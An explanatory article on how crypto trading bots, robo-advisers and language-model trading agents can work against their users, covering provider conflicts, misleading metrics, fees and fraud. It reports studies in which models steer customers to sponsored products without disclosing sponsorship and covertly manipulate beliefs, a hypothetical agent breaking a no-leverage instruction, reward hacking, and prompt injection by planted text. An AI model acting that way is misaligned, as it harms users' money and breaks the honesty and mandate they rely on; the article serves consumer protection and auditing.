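# Why crypto trading bots and AI portfolio tools can act against their users' interests, and how to audit their behaviour

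## What are trading bots and AI portfolio tools, and what do users hand over to them?

A trading bot is software that places buy and sell orders in a financial market on behalf of its user. Professional traders have used such programs for decades, and holders of cryptocurrency often run simple ones at home because crypto markets never close. In 2026 several large brokerages and exchanges began letting ordinary customers connect an account to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tell it in plain English what to trade. Users of these tools save time but give up some control, and how much control they give up varies greatly between tools. Whether a tool does what its user wants is a different question from whether it makes money, though the two are easy to confuse.

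### Three families of tool

A rule-based bot places orders by fixed rules that the user or the provider has set, and no language model makes any of the decisions. The simplest kind buys on a schedule, such as $50 of bitcoin every Monday regardless of the price. A rebalancing bot keeps a portfolio at fixed proportions by selling some of the assets whose share has grown and buying those whose share has shrunk. A grid bot keeps buy orders at regular intervals below the current price and sell orders at regular intervals above it, say every $100, so that it buys a little on each dip and sells a little on each recovery.

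A robo-adviser is an automated service that chooses and rebalances a client's portfolio. The client typically answers questions about age, savings goals and tolerance for losses, and the service picks and maintains a mix of funds for a percentage fee. A 30-year-old saving for retirement might end up with 90% in stock funds and 10% in bond funds without choosing any of the funds. Unlike the owner of a grid bot, that client has handed over the choice of investments.

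A trading agent is software built on a language model that reads a user's instructions and market data and places orders itself. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US brokerage, includes a sample request to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. That request can't be written as a fixed rule, so the model has to decide what counts as little known, which reports to trust and how much of each stock to buy.

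Product names don't reliably show which family a tool belongs to. The investing app Public sells what it calls agents, but *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a system in which the AI turns a customer's request into a visual plan, the customer approves it, and the plan then runs as fixed code that cannot trade outside the chosen conditions. Once running, it is a rule-based bot, although a language model helped write the rules. The finance company SoFi similarly contrasts its product Composer with tools that rely on AI to make trading decisions continuously. Composer's users can also run a backtest, which shows how a set of rules would have performed on past market data, before they switch the rules on.

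In Public's design, the model can mistranslate a customer's request, but the customer can check the translation before any money moves. A trading agent can misinterpret what the customer wants at every decision it makes.

### One cycle of a trading agent

A tool's mandate is everything the user has told it to do or not to do, whether in settings or in words. Another of Robinhood's sample requests is to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one stock and 80% in another. The user might also forbid the tool from trading with borrowed money, or from making any more trades after a drawdown of 15%. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point to a later low, so an account that peaked at $1,000 would reach that limit at $850.

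The agent first collects data. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools a connected agent can use, including ones that return a snapshot of the portfolio, current holdings and live quotes for up to 20 symbols. Suppose these show a $1,000 account with 13 shares of ROAR at $20 each, worth $260, and $740 of HMNI. The model then compares the holdings with the mandate. ROAR is $60 above its allotted share of the portfolio, so the agent should sell three shares. Another tool simulates the order and returns any warnings, and a separate one places the real order.

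The order then produces a fill, which is an executed order or part of one, with its price, size, time and fee. Prices move between decision and execution, so the three shares might sell at $19.96 instead of $20. This difference between the price expected at the decision and the price obtained is called slippage. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so four cents on $20 is 20 basis points. Losing twelve cents on one rebalancing is trivial, but an agent that trades all day can lose a similar amount on every order. After the agent puts the $59.88 from the sale into HMNI, the account holds $200 of ROAR and $799.88 of HMNI, and the next cycle starts from there.

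A rule-based bot goes through the same steps, but the same inputs always produce the same order. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and it can also use material that formulas don't, such as news stories and social media posts. The broker keeps its own record of orders and fills, but the decision happens inside the model, which runs on another company's systems if the agent is an outside one.

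### What access the user grants

To do any of this, the software needs one of three levels of permission. Read-only access lets it see balances, holdings and past trades but not change them. The worst direct outcome is that a stranger learns the details of the user's finances, though the user can still lose money by following poor advice from the tool. Trading access lets the software buy and sell but not send money out of the account. A run of bad trades can still lose nearly the whole balance, although some users believe this limit keeps their money safe. Withdrawal access lets the software move the money elsewhere, and nobody can ordinarily reverse a confirmed transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns a crypto asset.

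Users can grant these permissions in several ways, and the method does a lot to determine how bad the worst case is.

| Way of granting access | How it works | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange key | The exchange issues a secret code for the software to use, and the user chooses which permissions it carries | Without withdrawal rights, trades that use up the balance; with them, an empty account |
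| Separate funded account | The user moves a chosen sum into its own account, and the software can trade only there | Loss of that sum, or more if the account allows borrowing |
| Wallet key | The user hands over the secret number that signs for an ordinary crypto wallet, which has no levels of permission | Everything in the wallet leaves at once |
| Smart-contract vault | The user deposits money into a program on a blockchain that permits only certain kinds of trade | Losses on permitted trades, or loss of the whole deposit through a flaw in the program |

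A separate account is an example of a hard limit, a restriction that the account, exchange or contract enforces and the model cannot override. An instruction typed into a chat, such as "never risk more than $500", is part of the mandate but isn't enforced this way. If the model misreads or fails to follow it, there may be nothing else to prevent a larger risk.

A tool may be able to read accounts it can't trade in. At Robinhood, an outside agent can place orders only in the dedicated account, but according to the company's overview it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to these agents, it warned that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment.

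Users of the crypto exchange Coinbase choose how much of their account an AI agent can access. Coverager's *Coinbase launches Coinbase for Agents* describes two options, the main account or an isolated portfolio from which the agent cannot see or touch the user's other holdings. Depending on this choice, the same agent with the same instructions can put a small stake or the user's entire Coinbase balance at risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that limits on trade size and total spending were planned but not yet available at launch.

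Customers can use Public's tool to automate money transfers as well as trades, according to the company's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*. One example from the launch is an instruction to move anything over $20,000 in a checking account into an investment portfolio.

### The launches of 2026 and who uses the tools

Public (2026) began rolling out its agents to selected members on 31 March. On 27 May Robinhood opened access to outside agents, which connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use other companies' data and services. At first these agents could trade only shares. In June Coinbase introduced its own connection for outside agents, giving the example of a user who wants to rebalance to 60% bitcoin. SoFi launched Composer the same month. Webull, another brokerage, also accepts outside agents. Its service is open to all US clients and covers shares,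 options, futures, event contracts and crypto, according to Finder, a comparison site.

All of these early products for outside agents required some technical confidence. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app. The customer only needs to name the agent, open the dedicated account and choose a model. For *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) watched a demonstration in which the user could choose from two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and give instructions as simple as an order for $200 of Ford stock.

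The products differ most in when they ask for the user's approval. Public asks only once, when the customer confirms a plan. After that, according to its disclosure, it will not give notice of a coming transaction or wait for confirmation. SoFi's rules also execute automatically once activated. On Coinbase, an agent can buy data, analyse it and trade on the result with no human involved, according to The Defiant, a crypto news site. Robinhood's outside agents are supposed to preview an order when the customer asks for a trade, but a customer who has told the agent to act without asking gives up that check. Robinhood's in-app agents require approval of each trade by default, and the customer can switch this off at any time. Under both Robinhood's and Public's terms, customers are responsible for the trades whether or not they approved each one.

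Customers may not keep the default of approving each order for long. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the in-app agents, advertises a coming feature called Loops, which will let an agent trade continuously or on a schedule. Robinhood gives the example of a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. Customers can hardly approve each order while they sleep, so the feature will give them a reason to turn approvals off.

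Robinhood has published the clearest figures on use. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and Robinhood announced in September that over 150,000 customers had one. By late October, customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That would be about $1,700 per account if there were 150,000 accounts, and less if the number has grown since.

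These numbers are small for Robinhood, which had 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion on its platform at the end of October (Robinhood, 2026). Roughly one customer in 200 had opened an agent account, and these accounts held less than 0.1% of the assets. Robinhood's year-old robo-adviser had 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion by late April. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that customers were mostly experimenting with the agents. Some used them primarily for research, and others ran several against each other to see which did best.

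Robinhood's announcement gives the widely repeated figure of nearly 30 million uses a day for its tools, which include looking up a quote or checking a balance. But Roberts describes these uses as transactions, writing that agents were transacting that many times a day by late September. The figure works out at around 200 uses a day for each customer with an agent account, and it does not show how many were trades.

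### When a tool departs from what its user wants

A divergence is a difference between what the tool did and what the mandate, or the user's evident interest, called for. This definition doesn't depend on whether money was lost, because a tool can easily make a profit while disobeying its user or lose money while obeying.

Suppose a user instructs a bot to buy $50 of bitcoin every Monday, and it does so for 26 weeks while the price falls steadily by 40%. The user has paid in $1,300 and holds about $1,000 of bitcoin. The bot made every purchase on the right day and for the right amount, so the loss came from the falling price and not from any divergence from the user's instructions.

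Suppose that a trading agent has $1,000 and a clear instruction never to use borrowed money or its equivalent. The agent buys $5,000 worth of perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that track an asset's price. Its leverage, the size of the position divided by the user's own money behind it, is five. The price rises by 10% and the account gains $500 before fees, where an ordinary purchase would have gained $100. The user may well be delighted, but the agent broke its instructions. If the price had fallen by a little under 20%, the user could have lost nearly all the money through liquidation, the forced closing of a leveraged position when losses have used up its collateral. An auditor who looked only at the balance would miss the agent's breach and flag the bot instead.

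The words "evident interest" cover what a mandate leaves out. A user who tells an agent to sell a holding today does not usually add that it should not sell at a third below the going price in a market with few buyers, because no sensible person would want that. This part of the definition is harder to apply than the rest because people can disagree about what a user evidently wanted, especially once they know how the trade turned out. A written instruction leaves much less room for disagreement.

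A tool can act against its user's interests for four main reasons. A provider that earns more when its customers trade more, or when they hold certain products, has a reason to design the tool to encourage those choices. A tool can also pursue the goal it was given when that goal is a poor substitute for what the user wanted. A language model can misread an instruction, override it, or give the user a false account of what it did. Outsiders can also interfere by stealing a key or by prompt injection, which means planting text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

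## How can the provider's earnings shape what the tool does?

Before the user gives any instruction, the company that supplies a trading tool chooses the starting settings, the list of funds or coins on offer and usually the venue, meaning the exchange or dealer that receives the orders. Any of these choices can affect how much the company earns. If one fund pays it more than another, the company can make that fund the default, and the software will then buy it for thousands of clients by following its rules, without anyone interfering with individual trades.

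Users can often change the settings, but many don't. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe research in which investors who had held only shares stayed at a robo-adviser's default of 50% in shares. First-time users were the least likely to move away from the default. Comparing providers is also hard. Audits from around 2018 to 2020 found that robo-advisers could give a client the same risk label but recommend very different portfolios, and that some of their questions had no visible effect on the label. A client who uses one service sees only one recommendation, so a poor one is hard to recognise.

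### The cash in Schwab's robo-adviser

Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, launched a robo-adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and charged no advisory fee for it. The service put clients' money into funds and cash, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022), it kept between 6% and 29.4% of client assets in cash.

Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the clients and kept the difference. Schwab's management set the cash levels in advance to reach minimum revenue targets, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary of the regulator's order. By 2018 Schwab had made almost $46 million this way.

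According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US investment advisers, Schwab's disclosures to clients from March 2015 to November 2018 instead attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" (*Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees*, 2022). Schwab also advertised the service as having no hidden fees. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns while leaving them with the same amount of risk.

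Suppose a client has $50,000 in the service, with 12% of it, or $6,000, in cash, and the other investments return four percentage points a year more than the cash. The client gives up $240 a year, or 0.48% of the account, which won't appear as a charge on any statement. With 29.4% in cash, the client would give up $588 a year.

The provider may gain much less than the client loses. My Money Blog, a personal finance site, quotes a later disclosure in which Schwab said its bank earned about 1.03% a year on such cash in early 2022, after paying clients their interest. That is about $62 a year on $6,000.

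The four-point gap is only an assumption, and the cash would have helped in a year when shares and bonds both fell. But even then the divergence would have remained. Schwab had told clients that it chose the cash level as part of a method for investing their money well, but it had set the level to meet its own revenue targets.

In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. This was made up of about $46 million in profits, $5.6 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. The subsidiaries also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and advertised the service. Schwab responded that the SEC's order acknowledged that the company had addressed the matters years before.

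Schwab's brochures did tell clients that they held more cash than competitors' clients because they paid no fee. Seward & Kissel add that in Schwab's internal models, the cash lowered returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have. So a typical client may have done no worse than with a rival that charged openly. The SEC objected that clients couldn't make this comparison themselves, because Schwab had described the product as free of hidden fees and had not told them what the cash would cost.

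### Income that grows with trading

A tool that trades often can make money for a broker or exchange even if it does nothing for the customer. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* reports that Polymarket, OKX, Bybit and Kraken, all exchanges with roots in crypto, have made it easier for AI agents to place trades because bots trade frequently and exchanges depend on trading volume.

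Robinhood earned most of its revenue from transactions in the third quarter of 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* puts transaction revenue at $867 million out of a total of $1.42 billion. Crypto trading brought in $120 million on $50 billion of trades, about 24 cents for every $100 traded.

At that average rate, a user who buys $1,700 of crypto and holds it earns the broker about $4. If a bot trades the equivalent of the whole balance every week, the broker earns about $212 in a year, an eighth of the account. The user's instructions might permit all of those trades. A user who asked the bot to "look for opportunities" would struggle to show that any particular trade was unnecessary.

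A provider's earnings can also depend on the type of trade. Robinhood earned $399 million from options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, and $121 million from shares. This gives the company a reason to make options prominent in its tools, but it is far from evidence that its agents push customers towards options or trade more than they should. An auditor would need to check the trading records for either pattern.

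Brokers can also earn money from where they send orders. Under payment for order flow, a trading firm pays the broker to send it customers' orders and profits from the small gap between buying and selling prices. The customer may pay no commission but get a slightly worse price. In December 2020 the SEC charged Robinhood with misleading customers about this source of income between 2015 and late 2018. The SEC found that worse prices had cost customers $34.1 million, after subtracting what they saved on commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

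This conflict is especially hard to detect when a trading agent places the orders. The agent can decide what to buy and when, but the broker decides which firm fills the order. If the price is a few hundredths of a percent worse than it could have been, neither the agent nor the user will detect the difference unless they compare it with prices elsewhere at the same moment.

Crypto exchanges may have a stake in the coins they list. The New York attorney general's *Virtual Markets Integrity Initiative Report* (2018) warned that exchanges often traded for their own benefit, held large amounts of crypto and in some cases issued coins that they also listed. If such an exchange offers a bot with a preset list of coins, it has a reason to include its own. An exchange paid to list or promote a coin has a similar reason to feature it.

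### Paid data and advertisements inside tools

Selling extra information to agents is a newer source of income. In September, Robinhood announced Agent Apps, subscriptions that give its in-app agents premium data from other companies. Most cost $10 a month, and one that looks for options trades costs $30. The first month of each is free.

These prices are high compared with what customers have in their agent accounts. The average account held about $1,700 or less in late October, so a $10-a-month subscription would cost roughly 7% of the account each year, and the $30 one about 21%. The data would have to improve annual returns by that much to pay for itself. For a professional with $1 million, the same $120 a year would be about 0.01% of the account. Customers decide whether to subscribe, but several of the apps concern options, which earn Robinhood more trading income than any other product.

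Other companies' tools may carry advertisements too. Agents often fetch information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood also uses for outside agents. Whoever runs a tool can put paid content in its results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed public MCP tools in November and found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%).

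Where there were advertisements, however, the agent often had little chance of recognising them. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. The advertisements changed when a question suggested the user wanted to buy something, while the labelling stayed the same. The survey covered tools of every kind and had no access to the many servers that require a login. The results are still a reason to ask who pays for the data behind an agent's decision, since the agent might treat a paid mention of a coin as ordinary research.

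### Do language models favour a sponsor?

A provider can influence a language model much more directly, by telling it which products earn the company money. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by giving 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with a hidden instruction that suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

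With only a mild hint from the provider, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to customers who seemed wealthy 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor. The models responded less consistently to changes in the airline's commission than to the customer's wealth.

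In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. Their answers contained no false facts about either flight and usually included the price, but on average they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. An auditor who checked only for false statements would have missed the problem.

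Instructions to put the customer first made most models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it over 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests. All of these models have since been superseded, and the rates varied too much between models to assume they hold for the newest ones.

Customers may be able to protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. When the customer asked for a table first, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive choice hard to justify.

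Asking for a comparison table might also work for investments if the table included fees, but it can't be relied on. Maier and colleagues also had the models promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, to a user in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000, and the researchers do not expect comparison tables to solve this problem. When a trading agent buys overnight, no customer is present to ask for a table, and an instruction given weeks earlier to compare costs before every purchase may not have the same effect.

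A chatbot's recommendations can strongly influence what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot only showed sponsored books first, the share was slightly higher, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2%.

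Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to each promoted book made no statistically significant difference, and 55.5% of participants still chose one. Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and people might be more careful with their savings. But an agent that trades without approval can favour a sponsor's fund without having to persuade anyone to buy it.

In a larger study with 10,101 participants, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, health and finance. The model was able to change people's beliefs and behaviour, though the effects differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so an auditor who judges a financial chatbot by counting suspicious phrases in its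 transcripts could be misled.

A tool's preference for certain products does not prove that somebody paid for it. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) describes experiments in which seven models consistently preferred particular investments, such as Apple and Microsoft shares, even after attempts to correct the bias. To show that a provider's earnings are responsible, an auditor would have to run the same model with and without the provider's hidden instructions and compare the results.

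These experiments also do not represent how every company advertises. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT and promised to label them clearly and keep them separate from answers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Salvi and colleagues' discouraging result on labels concerns a different design, in which the chatbot promotes products in its own words. Investors face the greatest danger when the model that gives the advice also has instructions about what to sell.

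### False and exaggerated bots

Some providers make money by claiming to have a bot. *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* (2024), a customer advisory from the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), warns about people who promise huge returns from AI trading software. This claim suits fraudsters because customers expect the method to be secret and don't expect to understand it.

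Mirror Trading International, a South African company, is the largest example. It told customers that a proprietary bot would trade their pooled bitcoin profitably in the currency markets. According to the CFTC, the company and its head, Cornelius Steynberg, took in at least 29,421 bitcoin, worth more than $1.7 billion by March 2021, from people around the world, including about 23,000 in the United States. The CFTC alleged that they misappropriated all of it and lost money on the little trading they did. In 2023 a US court ordered Steynberg to pay over $1.7 billion in restitution and a penalty of the same size.

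Victims of such a scheme have no tool to audit, because the returns on their screens are invented. Studying the bot's supposed strategy would therefore be wasted effort. It is more useful to check whether an independent exchange or broker can confirm the trades.

Real, registered businesses have also exaggerated, though less dramatically. In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' own data to help choose investments, which the SEC found it did not do. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. In 2018, in its first cases against robo-advisers, the SEC had fined Wealthfront and Hedgeable for misleading investors about their products.

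A product whose provider overstates its abilities may still invest sensibly and even make money. But the client did not get what the provider described, and may have chosen the product over a cheaper fund because of a capability it didn't have.

Social media has made exaggeration easier. The Los Angeles Times describes a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that boasted of a 5,860% return in two days on Polymarket. Another account, run by an AI agent, later showed that the claims were impossible. Jay Malavia, who co-founded a company that makes trading software, told the newspaper that a firm with a bot that worked would not give it away. His point applies to many bots sold for a small monthly fee, because a reliable edge would be worth far more to its owner than the subscriptions.

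General-purpose AI may help people spot fraudulent investment offers. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports that seven leading models identified the frauds among twelve investment scenarios better than a group of 1,201 people did. The models also resisted pressure from investors who had already made up their minds. Someone tempted by a bot that promises steady high returns could reasonably describe the offer to a chatbot first, as long as the seller doesn't supply the chatbot.

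### What clients get in return

A tool can have conflicts of interest and still be a good deal overall. Human advisers have conflicts too, and their fees and minimum balances often exclude people with modest savings. Gamba and colleagues note that robo-advisers gave these people diversified, low-cost portfolios and automatic rebalancing, which would have been difficult to manage by hand. A client who pays a small hidden cost may be better off than one who puts everything into two favourite shares.

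In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage that introduced an automated tool for choosing shares. Customers who had held fewer than five shares became more diversified after adopting it, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. The tool also reduced common mistakes, such as selling winners too early while holding on to losers.

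Customers who already held more than ten shares, however, saw little change in diversification. They traded more after adopting the tool, but their average performance did not improve. If a broker is paid by the trade, the same software can therefore help a beginner considerably while mainly producing extra commissions from someone more experienced.

Disclosure can help if it is specific. In a later example, Schwab said its bank earned about $103 a year on a $100,000 account with 10% in cash, a figure that a client can compare with another company's fee. Vaguer explanations can be counterproductive. Gamba and colleagues cite research in which explanations of automated advice sometimes increased users' trust without improving their understanding. The SEC proposed going beyond disclosure with conflict-of-interest rules for the algorithms themselves, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

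Competition should also push providers towards better products, and it has clearly helped to lower fees. It does less to improve the quality of advice, which customers find hard to judge. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (McCreadie, 2025) reports a laboratory study of 64 people in which participants were more satisfied with extroverted chatbot advisers, even though those advisers gave worse advice. A provider competing for satisfied customers could therefore improve the chatbot's manner without improving the portfolio.

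## How can a bot do exactly what it was told and still harm its user?

A tool can harm its user even when its provider gains nothing from it. A person may want savings that grow without ever falling far enough to delay buying a house, but software can't measure that. It needs a number or rule to stand in for what the user wants, such as the share of trades that make money or a fixed split between two assets. The tool will keep to that number or rule even when it no longer serves the user.

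AI researchers call one version of this problem reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards finds an effective but unintended way to earn them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the system is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. A rule-based bot doesn't learn or search for loopholes, but from the start its rule can be a poor stand-in for what the user wants.

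### A very high win rate

Many people judge a bot by its win rate, the share of its trades that make money. A bot can easily get a high win rate by doubling its stake after each loss. Suppose a bot bets $10 on whether a price will rise or fall, and each bet is a fair coin toss that pays even money. If the bot loses, it bets $20, then $40, and so on, until it wins or has lost eight times in a row. A win at any point covers the earlier losses and leaves a $10 profit. After three losses, for example, the bot is down $70 and stands to win $80 on the fourth bet.

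The chance of eight straight losses is 1 in 256. The bot therefore gains $10 in 255 of 256 rounds, a win rate of 99.6%. In the other round it loses $2,550 ($10 + $20 + $40 and so on up to $1,280). The 255 winning rounds earn the same amount, so the expected gain is zero before fees and negative after them.

A user who runs one round a day has a 50% chance of going 177 days without the big loss. Nearly six months of unbroken profit would convince most people that the bot works. By the end of a year, about three in four such users would have had the big loss.

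Losses can also be concentrated in a few trades without any doubling rule. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,400 closed positions that LLM agents had held in perpetual futures, most of them in simulated accounts with live prices. Only 3.2% ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of the gross losses. The agents also failed to reduce their leverage in volatile markets. A win rate counts a liquidation the same as a loss of a few cents.

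### A grid that runs out of range

Suppose a grid bot trades a coin that costs $100, and the user sets a range from $70 to $130 with an order every $10. The bot buys three coins for $300 and places orders to sell one each at $110, $120 and $130. It keeps $240 in cash for orders to buy one each at $90, $80 and $70. The user has put in $540 altogether. Whenever the bot buys a coin, it places an order to sell it $10 higher.

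| What the price does | What the bot does | Value of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to $90, then returns to $100 | Buys one coin, sells it for $10 more | $550 |
| Rises straight to $130 | Sells all three coins | $600 |
| Falls straight to $70 | Buys three more coins | $420 |
| Falls on to $60 | Nothing, as it has no cash left | $360 |

While the price moves up and down inside the range, the bot collects $10 on each swing. If the price falls below the range, the user has six coins and no cash. Had the user kept the original three coins and $240, the account would be worth $420 at a price of $60. If the price rises above the range, the bot has no coins left and misses any further rise.

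*Dynamic Grid Trading Strategy* (Chen, Chen and Jang, 2025) proves that a grid of this kind has an expected value of zero before fees. The proof assumes that each step up or down is equally likely and that the user sells the coins once the price falls out of the range. In the example, a straight rise to $130 earns $60 and a straight fall to $70 loses $120, an average loss of $30. But the price usually moves back and forth before reaching an edge. It takes nine steps on average to get there, six more than a straight move needs. Those six steps make three extra swings that earn $10 each, which cancels the $30 loss.

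Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the coins after the price falls and starting a new grid around the new price. In their backtest on prices from January 2021 to July 2024, this did better than holding bitcoin, but they attribute much of the return to the large rise in crypto prices over those years.

The figures on a user's screen can hide the problem. The crypto exchange Binance (2022) defines "Grid Profit" as the profit from completed pairs of buy and sell orders, so it leaves out any fall in the value of coins the bot has bought but not yet sold. Binance's "Total Profit" includes it. Gainium, which sells trading bots, explains the difference on a help page because customers often ask about it. In its example, a bot with $1,000 reports a profit of $100 while the account is worth $990.

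Another Binance figure, "Annualized Yield", assumes that recent gains will continue for a year. A profit of $31.30 on $688.04 in 11 days is about 4.5%, but the formula turns it into 150.99% a year. A grid bot can easily make money for 11 days before the price drops below its range.

A user who wanted to buy more of the coin at lower prices may be content with six coins at $60, but a user who wanted a steady income will not, even though the bot placed the same orders for both.

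### Rebalancing into a fall

The results of rebalancing depend on the path the price takes, though investors often treat it as simply good practice. Consider two accounts that each start with $100, half in an asset and half in cash. One restores the equal split after each price move, and the other never trades.

| Path of the asset's price | Rebalanced | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles twice | $225 | $250 |
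| Halves twice | $56.25 | $62.50 |
| Doubles, then halves | $112.50 | $100 |

After the first doubling, both accounts hold $100 of the asset and $50 in cash. The rebalancing bot sells $25 of the asset, so only $75 is left to double again. When the price falls, the bot spends cash on an asset that then halves again. Rebalancing helps when the price comes back, but it leaves the user with less than holding would when the price keeps moving in one direction.

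Rebalancing is mainly meant to control risk. After two doublings, the account left alone has 80% of its money in the asset. If the price then halves, that account drops from $250 to $150, while the rebalanced one drops from $225 to $168.75.

This protection fails badly if the asset never recovers. Each time the price halves, the rebalanced account loses a quarter of its value, because the bot keeps moving cash into the asset. After ten halvings, the account left alone still has its $50 in cash, while the rebalanced one has $5.63 in total. This danger is remote for a broad share fund but serious for a single small coin. If the coin keeps falling, a bot told to keep 50% of the account in it will spend nearly all the cash buying more.

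### Fees on every trade

A trade can look profitable and still lose money after fees. DX Terminal Pro was a 21-day trading event in early 2026 in which AI agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that each swap of one coin for another cost 2.3%. At that rate, $100 buys $97.70 of a coin, and the user pays 2.3% again to sell it, so the price has to rise by about 4.8% for the user to break even. Buying and selling ten times at an unchanged price would reduce $100 to about $63.

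Most large exchanges charge much less, but a bot that trades often can still lose as much to fees. At 0.1% a trade, a bot that makes ten round trips a day will turn $100 into about $55 in 30 days if the price doesn't change. A bot that aims to catch every rise of 0.15% will lose money even when it succeeds, because a round trip costs 0.2%.

Numbers in an agent's instructions can add to these costs. When the DX Terminal Pro team tested its agents before launch, some treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target and traded back towards 33% every time they ran.

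Telling an agent to avoid fees creates the opposite problem, because an agent that never trades pays none. In the same tests, moving a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of reasoning records that cited the fee from 3% to 74%. Fees were the main reason for nearly a third of the agents' decisions to do nothing. The team cut that share to below 10% by showing the fee alongside the coins' typical daily price moves of 10–50%.

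Fees don't explain every loss. In the later futures trading, Barton and colleagues calculated that the agents lost $217,000 in total at a common fee rate and would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

### Scores that hide rare disasters

Professional investors try to account for risk with the Sharpe ratio. This is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of how much they vary. The ratio penalises unusually large gains as well as losses. Ignoring the safe return, a bot that earns 5%, 5%, 5% and 25% in four quarters has a ratio of about 1.2. If it gives up most of the last gain and earns 6%, the ratio rises to about 12, though the user is much worse off.

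*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a manager with no skill can get the highest possible Sharpe ratio. The best fixed strategy gives up large gains and in effect sells insurance against rare disasters. The manager can do this by selling put options, which give the buyer the right to sell an asset at a set price. The manager collects regular payments and shows modest, steady profits until the market crashes, and then owes a large sum.

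Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how misleading such a record can be. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have earned 41% a year from 1992 to 1999, with no losing years, by selling put options. A real hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998 and appears to have used a similar strategy. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in that fund.

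Goetzmann and colleagues found that the best method for a manager who can adjust the strategy along the way is to add leverage after a poor run, much as the doubling bot raises its stake. In 2007 the same economists reported in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* that managers can substantially game popular measures even when trading is expensive.

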